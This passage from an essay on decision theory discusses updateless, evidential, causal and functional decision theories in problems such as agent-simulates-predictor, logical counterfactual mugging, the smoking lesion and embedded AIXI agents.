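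He later added a note to the post saying that he no longer endorsed its direction, though he still endorsed most of its specific observations. In the note he gave no argument against the unification and said only that he would be excited if someone found something that seemed to work, which suggests that he changed his mind at least partly because the algorithm was missing. His change of mind is no reason to doubt the theorem, but it is some evidence that knowing the environment in advance is a large assumption and hard to replace with learning.

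### An agent that can compute the prediction

Taylor said it was unclear how to extend her analysis to problems like "agent simulates predictor", which Gary Drescher proposed. The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power instead of a simulation. The agent can simulate the predictor in full detail. According to *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, more computing power appears to hurt the agent in such problems.

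If the agent works out the prediction before it chooses, it no longer sees the prediction as something that could depend on its choice, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000, whatever the prediction is. The predictor understands how such agents choose, so it foresees this and leaves the million-dollar box empty. A less powerful agent, unable to compute the prediction, might have reasoned that the predictor would foresee its choice, taken only that box and left with $1 million.

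We can write this as a memoryless Cartesian environment, but not in a useful way. The predictor runs no copy, so the agent acts only once, and the prediction is a fixed fact about the world. The transition function leads to an empty box with probability 1, so two-boxing is the best policy and passes the causal test. The theorem holds in this environment, but the environment leaves out that the box is empty because the agent is disposed to treat the prediction as settled.

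We could instead treat the result of the agent's calculation as an observation, as if the boxes were transparent. A policy of taking one box whatever the calculation shows would then earn $1,000,000, provided the predictor understood the agent well enough to foresee it. But comparing policies this way requires states in which the same fixed calculation has different results. In the transparent problem, the predictor's simulation supplied a state with a full box even for an agent that would take both, but here nothing supplies a state in which the calculation comes out differently.

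In a related problem, the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and assumes that the agent will take both boxes if the program has not finished by then. Two programs that always take one box can then earn different amounts. One answers at once and earns $1,000,000. The other first simulates the predictor, which means simulating its own first N steps, so it runs out of time and earns nothing. Because the two programs have the same policy, the function U(π), on which the whole comparison between updateless and causal choice depends, is not well defined in this problem. The predictor responds to how long the agent thinks, which Taylor's model does not represent.

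### Ignoring what one has worked out

In the problems discussed so far, the updateless agent ignores observations when it chooses its policy. To succeed in "agent simulates predictor", it would also have to choose as if it had not yet made some of its own deductions, which is called *logical updatelessness*.

A variant of counterfactual mugging shows how this differs from ignoring a coin toss. The predictor looks at the billionth decimal digit of the square root of 2. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit should presumably assign probability 1/2 to each case. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 more than a policy of refusing, as it is with a fair coin. But once the agent has calculated that the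 digit is odd, it can see that paying loses $100 and that it could never have received the $10,000.

For a coin, the 1/2 is the long-run frequency of heads. The digit is the same in every run, so if it is odd, the state in which it is even has a visit frequency of 0. A modeller can still write 1/2 into the transition function. The theorem then applies, and the updateless policy is to pay. But the 1/2 now describes somebody's ignorance. The model has no rule for how much mathematics the agent should pretend not to know, and adding states would not supply one.

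Logical updatelessness is also harder to carry out. An agent that ignores only its observations can choose a policy at the start, and its later selves can look up what to do. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* points out that an agent's later selves will also have learned more logic. The early agent cannot write down a response to every theorem they might prove, so it has to hand over control to a program that it does not fully understand. The post compares this to the problem people face when they want a more capable AI system to do what they want.

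Demski suggested a partial solution in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs its logical inductor for a short time, chooses a policy using the inductor's early beliefs, and then follows that policy whatever it learns later. In "agent simulates predictor", the early inductor has not yet computed the prediction, so it can still believe that the prediction will match the agent's choice. The agent therefore selects a policy of one-boxing, and it one-boxes even if it could later work out what is in the box.

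The agent has to decide when to stop thinking and choose a policy. If it waits too long, it will already know the prediction. If it chooses too early, it will hardly know any mathematics and may commit itself to a foolish policy. This trade-off is unavoidable because the agent cannot both use a fact and choose as if it did not know it. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because an agent that keeps acting on a bad early belief may never escape it, and because agents that commit themselves early may fail to coordinate with one another. These practical objections do not show that the ex ante standard is wrong. But in the simple problems of the earlier sections, an updateless policy never did worse than another by that standard because the initial probabilities were assumed to be correct.

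The agent may also have no earlier point of view to go back to. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski imagines robots that do not know their own utility functions. Half are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at 10, and half value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot values being destroyed at −100. A robot uses its utility function to calculate the value of an act, but the part of it that forms beliefs has no access to that function.

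A causal smoke-lover smokes, because smoking gains it 10 and has no effect on the hunter. An evidential smoke-lover takes smoking as a sign that the hunter is after it. Suppose every robot smokes on 1 in 1,000 occasions as an experiment. In equilibrium, evidential smoke-lovers then smoke on about 1.5 in 1,000 occasions. At that rate, 60% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, so an evidential smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50. It values not smoking at about −50 too, so it has no reason to smoke more often.

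Demski thought the evidential robots were making a mistake, and that choosing a policy in advance would not correct it, since the robots have never been more ignorant than they are now. A commenter replied with different payoffs that pose a problem for the causal robots. Here a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking if the hunter is going to kill it and loses 90 if not, while the other robots would always lose 100 by smoking. Since only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, one that does so can infer that the hunter will kill it and that it gains 10. A causal smoke-lover keeps its credence of 1/2 that it will be killed, values smoking at ½ × 10 − ½ × 90 = −40, and refuses. Another commenter defended the refusal, arguing that a robot with no knowledge of itself should be cautious. So it is unclear whether self-ignorance counts against evidential or causal decision theory. Taylor's agents don't face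 this difficulty, because they know their utility function from the start.

### Agents that are part of the world

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, drop the assumption that the agent stands outside its environment. In their model, a hidden state s influences both the agent's action a and what it perceives afterwards, e. For a single choice, the probabilities are

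P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The new factor, P(a | s), is the probability that the agent will take action a if the hidden state is s, so the agent's world model now also predicts the agent's own behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box. An evidential agent evaluates action a using P(s | a), and a causal agent uses P(s).

"Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" extends both theories to a series of choices and finds that causal decision theory has one natural extension while evidential decision theory has two. One kind of evidential agent updates its beliefs on its next action alone, and the other updates on its whole policy. In both cases the model must give every possible action a positive probability, because an agent cannot condition on something it considers impossible. The agent's actual policy is deterministic, so its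 model of itself is never quite accurate. The environment may even alter the agent's program so that it does not carry out the actions it planned.

A direct analogue of Taylor's theorem fails in this model. Cooper and colleagues count one-boxing as the best policy because adopting it is evidence that the box is full, but a causal agent still gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. The earlier results avoided this because the agent had some credence in being inside the predictor. Everitt and colleagues' agents remember their whole history and always know which choice they are making, so SIA makes no difference.

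Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, raise a more general challenge to theories that separate acts from states of the world, as Savage's does. They require that an agent be able to represent every proposition it can entertain, including propositions about itself, and that its model leave out events it considers impossible. The second requirement would conflict with the causal test, which has to compare buying the ticket with refusing it. If Beauty is certain that she always buys, she considers refusing impossible, and her model should leave it out. Taylor can make the comparison because her transition function covers every action in every state, including those the agent is sure it will never take.

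Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory replaces physical causes with logical ones. An agent following it asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a certain output. The procedure is an abstract object, like a computer program, so a change in its output changes what every instance of it does.

One way to make this precise is to draw a Bayes net whose variables include logical facts and to intervene on the fact "my procedure outputs a". What the agent then chooses can depend on which observations it keeps when it intervenes. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver takes a stranded agent into town only if he predicts that it will pay him once they arrive. In the logical diagram, arrows lead from "my procedure pays" to the driver's prediction, and from there to "I am in town". The agent is already in town when it chooses, so it has observed an effect of the fact it is about to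 set. If it keeps that observation, it concludes that it will be in town whether or not it pays, so it keeps its money. If it first forgets everything that its choice affects, it concludes that paying gets it rescued, so it pays. This question does not arise with physical causes, because the effects of an act are still in the future when the agent chooses.

It is also unclear where the arrows between logical facts should go. One suggestion is to connect two facts if a proof of one helps in finding a proof of the other. Another is to infer the connections from the beliefs a logical inductor held before it knew those facts. Neither is yet a worked-out definition. Someone who doubts that algorithms are more than our way of describing physical processes will also want to know which processes count as running the procedure, which is Oesterheld's problem again.

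Functional decision theory attributes the acts of every instance to a single choice, so combining it with SIA causes the same double counting as combining EDT with SIA. The available remedy is to replace SIA with a relative of SSA. This requires distinguishing logical arguments that the agent evaluates in its own reasoning from results that it reads from an external calculator, and any such line looks arbitrary. The theory therefore still needs a boundary, but around the agent's reasoning rather than around the whole agent, where Taylor drew it. Even then, the agent refuses to pay when the mugging depends on a digit, unless we add logical updatelessness separately. No analogue of Taylor's theorem seems to be known for this theory, and one would be hard to state without an agreed definition of the arrows.

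Other researchers have started from AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The most obvious way to make AIXI part of its environment is to have it predict its actions and perceptions as one sequence, even though it also chooses the actions. People had usually assumed that this design, "joint AIXI", would fail, but nobody had proved it. The paper establishes some results in its favour and some against.

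*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies joint prediction to groups of agents that model one another. Each agent uses its model of itself to predict agents that resemble it, and consistent mutual predictions are meant to make cooperation possible. In such designs, an agent's action can be evidence about the rest of the world, much as it is for an evidential agent. A counterpart to the theorem would therefore more naturally concern EDT than CDT, but none seems to have been proved. Stating one would require a way to rank policies that the environment might overwrite before the agent could carry them out.
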